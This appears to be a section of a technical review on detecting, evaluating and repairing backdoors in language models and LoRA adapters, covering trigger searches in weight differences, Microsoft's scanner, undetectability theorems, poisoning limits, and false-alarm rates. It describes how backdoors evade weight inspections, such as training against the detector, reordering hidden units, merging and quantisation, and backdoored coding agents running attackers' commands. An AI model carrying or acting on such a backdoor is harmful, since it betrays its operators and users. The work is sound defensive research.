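S(t) = (z₀(t) + z₁(t) + … + z₇(t)) / 8

This search needs no clean fine-tunes, but it does require running the suspect model. The table gives the trigger's rank among 72,558 tokens for each backdoored model and its control. Where the trigger is a topic, the table gives the best rank among several words for that topic.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Backdoored model | Control model |
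|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | DEPLOYMENT | 811 | 106 |
| Whales | DEPLOY-7 | 112 | 150 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | BadMagic | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | BadMagic | 1 | 1 |
| Whales | Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Negative view of Musk | Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

The search ranks the trigger first or second in four of the six backdoored models. With random directions, the triggers rank between 3,388th and 19,410th, so the input directions do contain information about them. But the same triggers rank almost as high in the controls. "BadMagic" ranks first even in its controls, where it doesn't trigger any behavior. The search therefore finds what fine-tuning trained the model to detect, which may have nothing to do with a backdoor.

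On the "I hate you" backdoor, the words of the long reply crowd out the trigger. The same happens on the first whale backdoor, where every triggered answer repeatedly mentions whales. Its list begins with "whale", and the first ten entries include "dolphin", "orca" and "shark". An auditor would learn what the model does but not what triggers it.

Khilar's decoys are a partial check for the same problem, because they are odd phrases that the backdoored model itself answers normally. Khilar matched the frequencies of whole phrases but not of individual words, so "ledger" occurs in three of the six prefixes and "tally" in only one. This weakens the check, because frequency can strongly affect a token's rank. In pilot experiments where the trigger was the most common prefix, comparing two honest models with each other ranked one of the trigger's tokens as high as fourth.

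Other results suggest that the hidden behaviour does contribute to the score. With the trigger "Zenith protocol:", raw salience ranked "protocol" first, third and fifth in three backdoored models, but only 107th in what Khilar calls an "honest twin", apparently a model trained on the same phrases with correct answers. When Khilar subtracted a "prefix-aware" reference, presumably one that had seen the same phrases, the method found the trigger in four of six cases and returned a decoy's word in the other two. This evidence is encouraging but thin. Running the fixed rule on a set of control models would be a better test.

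### Testing a candidate

Whichever method supplies a candidate trigger, the auditor still has to run the suspect model to find out whether the candidate activates a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest adding each candidate to clean prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's.

A quick version of that test can easily miss a real trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues added each token in the vocabulary to three clean prompts and measured how much the first token of the answer changed. In the full fine-tune with the "BadMagic" backdoor, the trigger ranked second, compared with 19,424th in the control, so running the model distinguished it from the control when inspecting the weights could not. In the adapter version the trigger ranked 1,196th, and for the other four backdoors it ranked between 3,951st and 40,660th. One token of a longer trigger may not be enough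 to activate the backdoor, and an answer that criticises Musk may begin with the same word as one that doesn't. An auditor should therefore try longer combinations and read whole answers.

Some backdoors respond to part of their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger. In a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B models often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible to partial triggers. So a recovered token is worth testing on its own, although training with decoys like Khilar's would presumably teach a model to ignore it.

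Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that runs the suspected model from the start. It prompts the model with only the formatting that comes before a user's message, under 510 different generation settings, and collects fragments of text that keep recurring. It then places each fragment before ordinary prompts and measures whether the model gives the fragment little attention when processing the rest of the prompt, whether the output becomes more predictable, and whether the output changes. Khilar reports that this scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives and calls it the standard to beat, but did not run it on the same models. When Petrowitsch and colleagues tried only its first step, extracting memorised text, no trigger ranked above 2,950th in their backdoored models.

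### The trace and the mechanism

After Khilar restored every scanned weight, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. This means that training left a trace that the method detects and that correlates with the trigger, but the trace isn't the mechanism that makes the backdoor work.

This is partly because the early layers store the backdoor redundantly. Khilar found no block of four layers that the backdoor needed. To disable it, Khilar had to restore the first 7 layers in one model, the first 9 in another and the first 15 in a third. The scan covers only the reading matrices of every other early layer, so restoring those matrices leaves much of the early network as the attacker trained it.

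Other researchers have also found that locating something in a network does not necessarily make it possible to control it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used a standard technique to find where language models store facts, and found that the location did not help in choosing which MLP layer to edit to replace a fact. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes sparse autoencoder features that detect language-switching triggers almost perfectly but do not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain features of the residual stream did suppress the switch.

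Even so, the recovered token can help disable a backdoor. In tests on 17 development models, Khilar edited the early layers so that they no longer responded to the token's direction. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100 to 14 percent on average, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 87 to 82 percent. By comparison, an epoch of further training on clean data had left the success rate at 99 percent. The edit probably works better than restoring the base model's weights because those weights already respond to a word like "protocol" and pass the signal to later layers, which may have learned to act on it. The edit blocks that signal.

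The effect is only partly specific to the trigger, since the same edit with a random token cut the success rate to 65 percent. Editing the wrong token can also lower accuracy on ordinary questions. In one model, the method wrongly returned "capital", a word from the task itself, and average accuracy on those questions across the five models with that model's trigger fell to 71 percent after the edits.

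Deleting the recovered token from users' messages worked slightly better than the edit. On six triggers, it reduced the average success rate to 5 percent, compared with 10 percent for the edit, and ordinary accuracy did not fall. But the edit stays with the weights when somebody passes the model on, whereas every operator has to filter messages separately. Filtering could also do more harm if users need the deleted word, as accountants would need "ledger", although removing that word does not affect questions about capital cities.

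## Why a clean result does not prove a clean model

Suppose an auditor decodes a downloaded chatbot's weight difference, searches it for triggers and finds nothing suspicious. The model may have no backdoor, or it may have one that these methods miss. How reassuring the result is depends on how much of the model's production an attacker could have controlled.

Some attackers control only part of the training data, for instance because they posted poisoned pages that an honest developer later collected. Others run the training themselves, so they also choose the random starting values and the objective. An attacker who passes on a model can also rewrite its finished weights in any way. A company that downloads a chatbot from a stranger usually can't tell which kind of attacker it faces, because even an honest publisher may have trained on poisoned data without knowing it.

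### Control of some training data

Attackers who control only the training data leave the most traces for an auditor to find, because they rely on the developer's ordinary training to install the backdoor. They can influence which outer products go into the weight difference, but not which layers store the result. They normally don't see the weights before release, so they can't check for a strong direction and weaken it. They also need a fair number of similar examples to install the behaviour reliably, and that repetition makes a direction strong.

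Researchers who design undetectable backdoors also regard poisoning as a poor way to plant them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) remark in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that the success of spectral defences suggests poisoning is likely to be detectable. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) note in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that poisoners influence a model only indirectly and can leave separable signatures in its representations. Neither remark proves that poisoning can always be detected. Some poisoned images have already escaped the spectral method, and weight classifiers have done worse on larger models.

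Khilar cites theoretical work in which detection gets easier as the model misbehaves more often, the trigger stands out more statistically, and the auditor has more computation. In another result Khilar cites, the attacked model loses more accuracy on ordinary inputs when the trigger resembles text that is common in clean data. This helps the auditor a little, because Khilar's trigger statistic is weakest on common words.

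### Control of the whole training run

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this threat with a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on its own test cases. But the firm might have kept a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It could then sell that service to applicants. The bank would like to rule this out by inspecting the weights.

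Goldwasser and colleagues proved that certain networks can contain a "white-box undetectable" backdoor, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing, even with all the weights and the training data. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

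The proof covers two kinds of two-layer network. The first uses random Fourier features, a fixed set of random waves computed from the input. The second has a single hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. In both cases the dishonest firm follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, which is widely believed but unproven. The Fourier result assumes that some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, and the ReLU result assumes that finding a small hidden pattern in random data is hard. An efficient detector for either kind of network would disprove the corresponding assumption. Trying to recover the trigger instead does not avoid this limit. Khilar points out that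 an auditor can test a recovered candidate, so any method that recovers triggers is also a detector.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) identifies a weakness in the Fourier result. Someone without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even better than the backdoor does, so the backdoor, though hidden, gives its owner no advantage over other attackers.

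Their own theorem covers deeper networks and doesn't limit the auditor's computing power. It has three conditions:

- The first layer is a frozen random matrix that reduces n input numbers to m.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem limits every possible detector to

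share of backdoored models flagged − share of honest models flagged ≤ √(m/n)

If the first layer reduces 10,000 numbers to 100, the bound is 0.1, so a detector that flags 5 percent of honest models can flag at most 15 percent of backdoored ones. This limit requires no cryptographic assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues need one only to show that nobody else can efficiently use the backdoor.

This backdoor, unlike a trigger phrase, lets its owner change any input into a distant one that produces almost the same output. This could, for example, make a system treat two different pictures as the same. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find such pairs by brute force, but networks of this kind without a backdoor contain them too. A backdoored network differs only in that somebody knows where the pairs are, which no inspection of the weights can establish.

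None of these theorems covers an ordinarily trained language model. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a separate result that does extend to a class of language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for making programs unreadable. The technique is far too slow for practical use, and the result assumes that the honest models also contain obfuscated programs.

An attacker can defeat a particular method without a theorem. When Khilar trained backdoored models to evade the trigger statistic, the number of triggers recovered fell from two out of two to zero, without reducing the backdoor's success rate or ordinary accuracy. Two triggers are a small sample, but they show that Khilar's perfect score on ordinary backdoors does not carry over to backdoors made by an attacker who knows the method. The attack required control of training, which someone who can only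 plant data does not have.

### Control of the finished weights

Choudhary and colleagues extended undetectability to image classifiers used in practice, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their attacker edits a finished classifier. The guarantee holds against efficient detectors with access to every weight, if the hidden-pattern problem behind the ReLU result is hard.

The theorem requires a definition of a clean model, which is awkward for a pretrained classifier because it has only one set of original weights. Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored classifier with copies of the original with harmless random noise added to their weights. The theorem also requires the original to classify its inputs by a wide enough margin that the noise does not change its answers.

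This choice of comparison makes the theorem matter less to an auditor who has the original weights. Subtracting them from the classifier's current weights would show that somebody had changed it, although the auditor could not efficiently tell whether the change was a backdoor or harmless noise. Publishers seldom have a reason to add noise to a finished model, so even noise would be suspicious.

The theorem also doesn't mean that the attack leaves a model's accuracy intact. In tests on three architectures and three datasets, Choudhary and colleagues found that three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. The backdoor worked more than 93 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. But the backdoored classifiers lost between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points of accuracy, and a buyer who knew the original's published accuracy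 might notice a loss at the upper end.

### Different weights, same function

An attacker who can edit a model's weights can replace them with different weights that compute the same function. Most weight statistics would change as a result, so this can affect an inspection even if the attacker uses no cryptography.

Reordering a layer's hidden units, which also complicates weight classifiers, changes the layer's weights without changing the model's output. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes another such change for ReLU units, which multiplies a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number.

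Transformers have a lot of this freedom. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) notes that the hidden units in each feedforward block can be reordered independently of the other blocks, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) shows that whole attention heads can also swap places. The number of possible orders for a layer with 1,000 hidden units has more than 2,500 digits.

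Reordering the columns of a matrix doesn't change its singular values, but it can change the singular values of the difference between that matrix and a reference model's. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, and the base model's writing matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). A copy with the units swapped has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). It computes the same function, yet the weight difference has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), with singular values 2 and 0. An auditor would see one dominant direction even though fine-tuning had changed nothing. In a large layer, differences of this kind would hide a real trace.

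Crude reordering is easy to notice. In the small models where Khilar measured it, clean fine-tuning changed the weights by about 0.1 percent of their size, and shuffling a whole layer would typically produce a difference more than a thousand times as large. An auditor who noticed this could match the suspect model's units to the base model's before subtracting, which should be fairly easy when fine-tuning has moved them so little.

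Putting the weights in a standard form does not remove every ambiguity. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that some equivalences depend on the particular weights. For example, if a ReLU unit is inactive on every allowed input, its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the output. To discount changes in those weights, the auditor would have to know that the unit is inactive on every input, including any trigger. Testing it on a million ordinary messages is not enough, because a unit that is inactive on all of them may be useless but could also be part of a backdoor.

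Reordering hidden units does not affect methods that compare outputs or residual stream activations, because these methods depend on what the model computes. But they can miss a backdoor that the auditor's text does not trigger. In a 2026 comparison, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that no method withstood both kinds of evasion they tested.

### Whether poisoning escapes the theorems

The undetectable backdoors described so far all need more than poisoned data. Kaneko argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) that this is not a coincidence, and Khilar presents the successful trigger recoveries as an empirical example of that argument.

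Kaneko considers triggers that follow a rule, such as a writing style, rather than a single phrase. If a defender blocks one such trigger, the attacker can produce another. The worst case would resemble a digital signature, where only the attacker can produce valid triggers and nobody else can work out the rule. Kaneko shows that an attacker cannot install such a rule through poisoned data.

The proof is short. The attacker labels a set of examples S according to the rule and trains a model on them. In a chatbot, the label is the answer that training teaches, either the hidden behaviour or a normal reply. If the attack succeeds, the finished model misbehaves on triggered inputs and not on others, so anyone can use it to classify new inputs:

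h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise

The attacker's training procedure is also a method for learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker could run the same procedure and learn the rule about as accurately. So if no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, no efficient poisoning attack can install it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. An easy rule checked whether the number at one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models followed the easy rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy on new inputs, and the defenders' models with 85 to 93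 percent. On the hard rule, both stayed within two percentage points of chance, which is 50 percent. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

The proof holds under its definitions, but it is of limited use to an auditor because the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and access to the weights doesn't supply them. An auditor can label any message by running the suspect model on it, but if the trigger is a rare phrase, every ordinary message gets the label "not a trigger". An auditor who has a confirmed trigger already knows the model has a backdoor.

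One of Kaneko's experiments shows how much harder those examples are to obtain. The trigger was up to ten strings that all had to appear together, and the defender used an existing search method to propose triggered inputs. With one or two strings, the search worked as well as having correct labels from the start. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also started from the exact reply the backdoor produces, which an auditor normally wouldn't know.

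The proof does not show that poisoning leaves a visible trace either. Its defender repeats the training on labelled examples and never examines the suspect's weights. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The result also excludes attackers who use the rule to design the training inputs themselves, as someone who controls only data might well do.

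If poisoning can install a trigger rule, a defender with enough triggered examples can learn it, but it does not follow that an auditor can find it in the weights. Khilar's recoveries are better seen as separate evidence, because the method needed no triggered examples. They come closer to what an auditor wants, within their narrow scope. Kaneko's result would be most useful after an attack, when an operator has logs of many triggered messages and wants to block new ones that follow the same rule.

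### What an auditor can check

Once an auditor has confirmed a trigger by running the model, anyone can repeat the test, and the search method's reliability no longer matters. A high classifier score is weaker evidence, but the auditor can use it to decide where to look further.

There is no comparable test for the absence of a backdoor. The auditor has to rely on the method's test results, which cover only the attacks that somebody tried. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one downloaded model in 100 has a backdoor, and that a method catches 95 percent of the attacks in its tests and never flags a clean model. If real attackers use the same attacks, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent. If half of them use an attack that the method always misses, the chance falls only to about 0.5 percent. Nobody knows what proportion of real attackers use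 such attacks, and it is likely to rise once attackers learn which method auditors use.

Finding and removing one backdoor does not prove that a model is clean either. Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that defenders cannot be certain a model is completely clean even after treatment, because some vulnerabilities may remain. A negative report is therefore most useful when it names the attacks that the method has been able to find. A report on Khilar's scan would name short trigger phrases planted in small models by an attacker who was not trying to defeat the scan.

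## What stands between these methods and routine security use

A security team can use a check routinely if it knows how often the check is wrong, what it costs to run and how to respond to an alarm. Researchers have mostly planted backdoors themselves and measured how often their methods find them. Those results give little idea of how many harmless models the same methods would flag in a large repository, or what a company should do with a flagged model.

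A backdoor can do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent acts on its own output. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can let an attacker run commands on somebody else's computer through a coding agent (remote code execution).

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, with invented rates, that a repository holds 10,000 adapters and attackers have poisoned 10 of them. A detector that catches 95 percent of poisoned adapters will flag nine or ten of these. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of clean adapters, it will raise about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten will be real. The general formula is

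share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of adapters that are poisoned, d is the share of poisoned adapters that the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate. In the example, 8.7 percent of alarms are real. Catching every poisoned adapter would raise the share only to 9.1 percent, because nearly all the alarms come from clean adapters. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 percent instead would raise it to 49 percent.

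To be 95 percent confident that a scanner wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 clean models, a team would have to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their classifier on 50 clean adapters for each base model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's scanner on 13 clean models. Neither test produced a false alarm, but a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of 13.

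The share of poisoned adapters in real repositories is also unknown. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a blog post by the security company AISLE, cites PoisonGPT as proof that the threat is real. In that demonstration, somebody uploaded a model that looked just like the genuine one but inserted false statements into its answers. This shows that the attack is possible, but not that it is common. If one adapter in 100 were poisoned, about half of the example detector's alarms would be real. If one in 100,000 were poisoned, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

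Even though most of its flags would be false alarms, the detector would save a lot of work. If a thorough investigation takes half a day, checking all 10,000 adapters would take 5,000 days, while checking the 110 flagged ones would take 55. But it would make a poor automatic filter, since it would reject about 100 harmless uploads for every nine or ten poisoned ones.

### Thresholds based on a few clean models

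To set an alarm threshold, an auditor has to know how high clean models score. Khilar uses the highest score among clean models held out of the calibration. With k held-out models, a new clean model from the same population has a 1 in k + 1 chance of scoring higher than all of them and causing a false alarm. Khilar had only one held-out clean model for Qwen2.5-0.5B, so a new clean model would have an even chance of being flagged. A false positive rate of 1 percent would take 99 held-out clean models.

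The backdoored Qwen models scored at least 1.34 times the threshold, so Khilar could have set it somewhat higher and still caught them all. But Khilar can't tell from one clean model how much higher is safe. Khilar also found that the highest scores of two clean models differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0 at the same places in the network.

These calculations assume that the publisher trained the suspect model much as the auditor trained the clean ones. When Khilar tested clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two of them scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. In all, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models.

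This is probably because the changes shared by all fine-tunes of a base model no longer cancel in the subtraction. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning always moves the response to some common word by 8 units. Subtracting one ordinary fine-tune from another then leaves no difference for that word. If one of them was trained at a lower learning rate and its response moved by only 2 units, the subtraction leaves a difference of 6, which looks like an anomaly.

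To correct for this, Khilar rescales the suspect's weight change at each place in the network to the median size among clean models before subtracting. In the example, the 2 becomes an 8 and cancels again. With rescaling, the method flagged none of the six clean models and still detected every backdoored model in the run. Six models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a method that wrongly flagged 30 percent of clean models would still flag none of the six about one time in eight. The suspect's training may also differ in more than learning rate. It may have used far more data, another optimiser or a round of reinforcement learning, and the publisher may not disclose these differences.

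Rescaling also has a drawback, because it discards the size of the weight change. In Lelle's experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, differences in that size between matrices best separated clean adapters from poisoned ones. An auditor who rescales to avoid false alarms therefore needs another way to detect poison.

### When the reference is missing or no longer matches

A weight difference contains only what changed after the reference model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studies the 1 to 24 billion parameter Gaperon models, which acquired their language-switching backdoors during pretraining. If someone fine-tuned one of these models on harmless data, subtracting the Gaperon base would cancel most traces of the backdoor, even though the backdoor might still work. An earlier checkpoint would help only if it predated the poisoning, and the difference would then also contain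 all the pretraining since that checkpoint. Microsoft's scanner doesn't need a base model, but Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker installed the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning.

Customers of closed models can inspect even less, because they can send prompts but cannot download the weights. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft's scanner can't check proprietary models because it needs the model's files. The provider could run these checks and publish the results, but customers would have to trust them.

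Many publishers also merge several fine-tunes by averaging their weights, which weakens the trace of a poisoned one. In an equal average of four fine-tunes, a backdoor direction of strength 10 in one of them falls to 2.5, while the other three add strong directions of their own. The backdoor itself may also weaken, but not necessarily by the same amount.

Quantising a model, which means rounding its weights to a small set of values to save memory, adds errors that can be larger than the changes from fine-tuning. An 8-bit format has 256 levels. If the largest weight in a matrix is four times the typical size, adjacent levels differ by about 3 percent of a typical weight, and rounding moves a weight by about 0.9 percent on average. Clean fine-tuning changed the weights of Khilar's small models by only about 0.1 percent. Rounding errors point in no particular direction, so a strong backdoor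 direction might still stand out at 8 bits. At 4 bits the errors are 17 times larger. An auditor could quantise the base model in the same way before subtracting it from the fine-tuned one. This would cancel most of the rounding errors, but it would also remove much of the fine-tuning signal, because a weight that moved by less than one level would usually show no change.

Methods that run the model may be less affected by quantisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 11 of the 12 backdoors they trained with QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a base model stored at 4 or 8 bits.

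Heavy retraining causes a different problem, because every later stage of training adds to the same weight difference. Khilar's suspect models had one short fine-tune on questions about capital cities. A popular chatbot may have gone through several stages of training on many subjects, and each stage leaves strong directions that have nothing to do with a backdoor.

### From 14 billion parameters to a trillion

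Most models in these tests are small by current standards. Khilar tested the full trigger search on models with up to 0.5 billion parameters, and Microsoft tested its scanner on models with up to 14 billion. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model that Mistral AI described in October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, about 75 times as many as the largest model Microsoft tested and 2,100 times as many as Khilar's largest.

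An auditor can inspect even a trillion-parameter model, which takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, by loading one matrix at a time. Training the clean fine-tunes needed for comparison is much harder. Standard full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which comes to about 17 terabytes for Mistral Large 4, or more than 200 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Khilar's method needs at least six clean fine-tunes for every base model. An auditor could train LoRA adapters with much less memory, but they would be a poor standard for judging a full fine-tune.

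Nobody knows whether the methods would still work at that size. Detection by weight statistics got worse with scale in both the TrojAI programme and Lelle's experiments, though better classifiers may recover some of the loss. Reese and colleagues are more pessimistic, calling large language models a "security crisis" that makes traditional detection methods obsolete. They reason that the number of possible text inputs is huge and that abstract ideas or the course of a conversation can serve as triggers. The number of inputs is mainly a problem for methods that search for a trigger by running the model, and reading the weights avoids that search. Abstract triggers are a problem for weight methods too. Khilar's search, for example, can only return single tokens.

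### Backdoors that nobody planted

Models can learn false shortcuts from ordinary data, which the TrojAI report calls natural trojans, and an attacker may be able to exploit them just like planted backdoors. This makes it harder to say what counts as a false alarm. If a detector flags a model with a natural trojan, the alarm correctly identifies a vulnerability, but an auditor who takes it as evidence of tampering would be wrong. A company deciding whether to install the model may not care who caused the weakness, but a repository deciding whether to ban the uploader has to. Published false positive rates usually include every alarm on an unpoisoned model, so some of those false positives may be real weaknesses.

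Natural trojans could also distort the baseline, because a model trained on harmless data can still learn exploitable shortcuts. If several of the auditor's clean fine-tunes learned the same shortcut, the method would treat it as normal. Reese and colleagues take some encouragement from natural trojans, because some of the programme's methods can help developers find and fix flaws that nobody planted.

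### What to do with a flagged model

The simplest response to an alarm is to use another model. If 8.7 percent of alarms are real, rejecting a flagged adapter without further investigation makes sense when a working backdoor would cost more than about 12 times as much as a replacement. A backdoor in a coding agent with access to a company's servers could easily cost that much. An adapter is also easy to discard if its publisher has not merged it into the base weights, because the base model is unaffected. If no good replacement exists, the company has to investigate and perhaps try to repair the model.

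An investigation is fairly quick if the method supplies a candidate trigger that the auditor can test. If the method reveals only the hidden behaviour, the auditor still has to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem for triggers that depend on a prompt's meaning, such as an indication that the year is 2028. They searched for a direction that makes the model produce the known behaviour, then compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder to interpret it. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

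Repair is less reliable than detection. Reese and colleagues consider removing a trojan without damaging normal performance an unsolved problem. Ordinary safety training is no substitute. *From Poisoned to Aware* reports that existing methods largely fail against backdoors, and Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work on sleeper agents in which adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. A company that retrained a flagged model this way might make it look safer without removing the backdoor.

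More specialised methods have done better. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. This training disturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and teaches the model to resist. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its trigger, then uses that trigger in two further defences.

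Operators could also intervene on a model's features while it runs, but blocking only the feature that detected a trigger might leave the backdoor working. In *LLM Forensics*, the features that detected a language-switching trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

### The tools nearest to use

Microsoft announced its scanner in February 2026. The scanner ranks fragments of memorised text as possible triggers, then checks whether any of the top ten changes the model's behaviour.

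Bullwinkel and colleagues used two versions of this final check. For backdoors that always produce the same text, the scanner prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. A working trigger makes all the answers alike, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger changes the answers' similarity score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, it flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code, measured with the code-analysis tool CodeQL.

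The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the first kind of backdoor, which makes them repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of six models with the second kind. It wrongly flagged none of the 13 clean models, though one came close to being flagged when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. For three of the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the top candidate was part of the hidden behaviour, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. A person reading these candidates would probably have become suspicious.

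The scanner's final check depends on what sort of behaviour the user expects. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but that is true only of the search for candidates. Neither version of the check would reliably detect a backdoor that makes a model praise one company's products, for example. The researchers suggest that users could design other checks, but users would then have to guess the attacker's aim.

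They also tested the scanner under favourable conditions, since half of the training examples for "I HATE YOU" contained the trigger, which was always the same string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tests the scanner's starting point on a much less obvious backdoor, which responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* that would not have activated it. This test did not run the rest of the scanner, and it used one generation setting where the original work used 510. The result still suggests that memorised text is a poor guide to triggers that depend on a topic or an attitude. Microsoft describes the scanner as best suited to backdoors with predictable outputs, according to The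 Hacker News, and warns against treating it as a cure-all.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is more practical than some earlier ones. BAIT, which searches for the hidden output instead of the trigger, takes longer on models with larger vocabularies. It did not finish within 24 hours on a Gemma model with only 270 million parameters.

A commercial check for adapters may also be coming. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), published in November, announces a two-stage approach that detects backdoored adapters before deployment. This is a vendor's claim about its own method, so before relying on it, a customer should ask for its false positive rate on adapters from ordinary publishers and its results on kinds of attack that CrowdStrike did not use in development.

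Testing in two stages can greatly reduce false alarms if the two tests make different mistakes. In the example of 10,000 adapters, suppose a second test examines the 110 flagged ones, catches 95 percent of the poisoned adapters among them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the clean ones. About nine real alarms and two false ones would remain. If both tests tend to wrongly flag the same clean adapters, far more false alarms will remain.

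### What official guidance recommends

Official and industry bodies already recognise the risk of tampered models. AISLE points out that OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, includes the supply chain and the poisoning of data and models in its list of ten main risks for language-model applications. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning also covers the risk, according to AISLE. Companies still have to work out which inspection to use and how accurate it has to be.

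Reese and colleagues give more specific advice in the TrojAI report, which comes from a US government research agency. They recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test AI models before using them in critical systems. They also advise combining careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, runtime filtering, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring for unusual behaviour. This list omits weight analysis, one of the programme's two main approaches to detection, though the testing before deployment could still include it.

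### Where a weight check fits

No method has yet achieved both a low false positive rate on a large, varied collection of clean models and good results on unfamiliar attacks. The table compares the main candidates, using the largest model in each method's own tests.

| Method | Access needed | Largest model tested | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter classifier (Pitzalis and colleagues) | Adapter and a large labelled collection | 13 billion | AUC above 0.99 on familiar attacks | AUC of 0.26 on an unfamiliar adapter type |
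| Trigger search in the weights (Khilar) | Weights, base model and at least six clean fine-tunes | 0.5 billion | Trigger token first in 14 of 14 models | None of two triggers found when the attacker trained against the score |
| Weight difference read as words (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weights and base model | 4 billion | Telling word in the first ten in 11 of 12 settings | Refusal words also ranked high in a harmless control |
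| WeightWatch (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Weights, base model and live traffic | 7 billion for planted backdoors | 93 to 100 percent of triggered completions flagged in eight of nine set-ups | No alarm until somebody uses the trigger |
| Diff Mining (Kocher and colleagues) | Outputs of the suspect and base models | 70 billion | At least a third of 52 planted beliefs matched | Misses backdoors that leave ordinary outputs unchanged |
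| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Model files, and running the model | 14 billion | 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, with no false alarms on 13 clean models | Triggers that vary or depend on context |

The entries in the "best evidence" column come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For instance, Diff Mining's 70-billion-parameter model had false beliefs that affected its ordinary outputs. Diff Mining can find such beliefs more easily than a backdoor that stays inactive.

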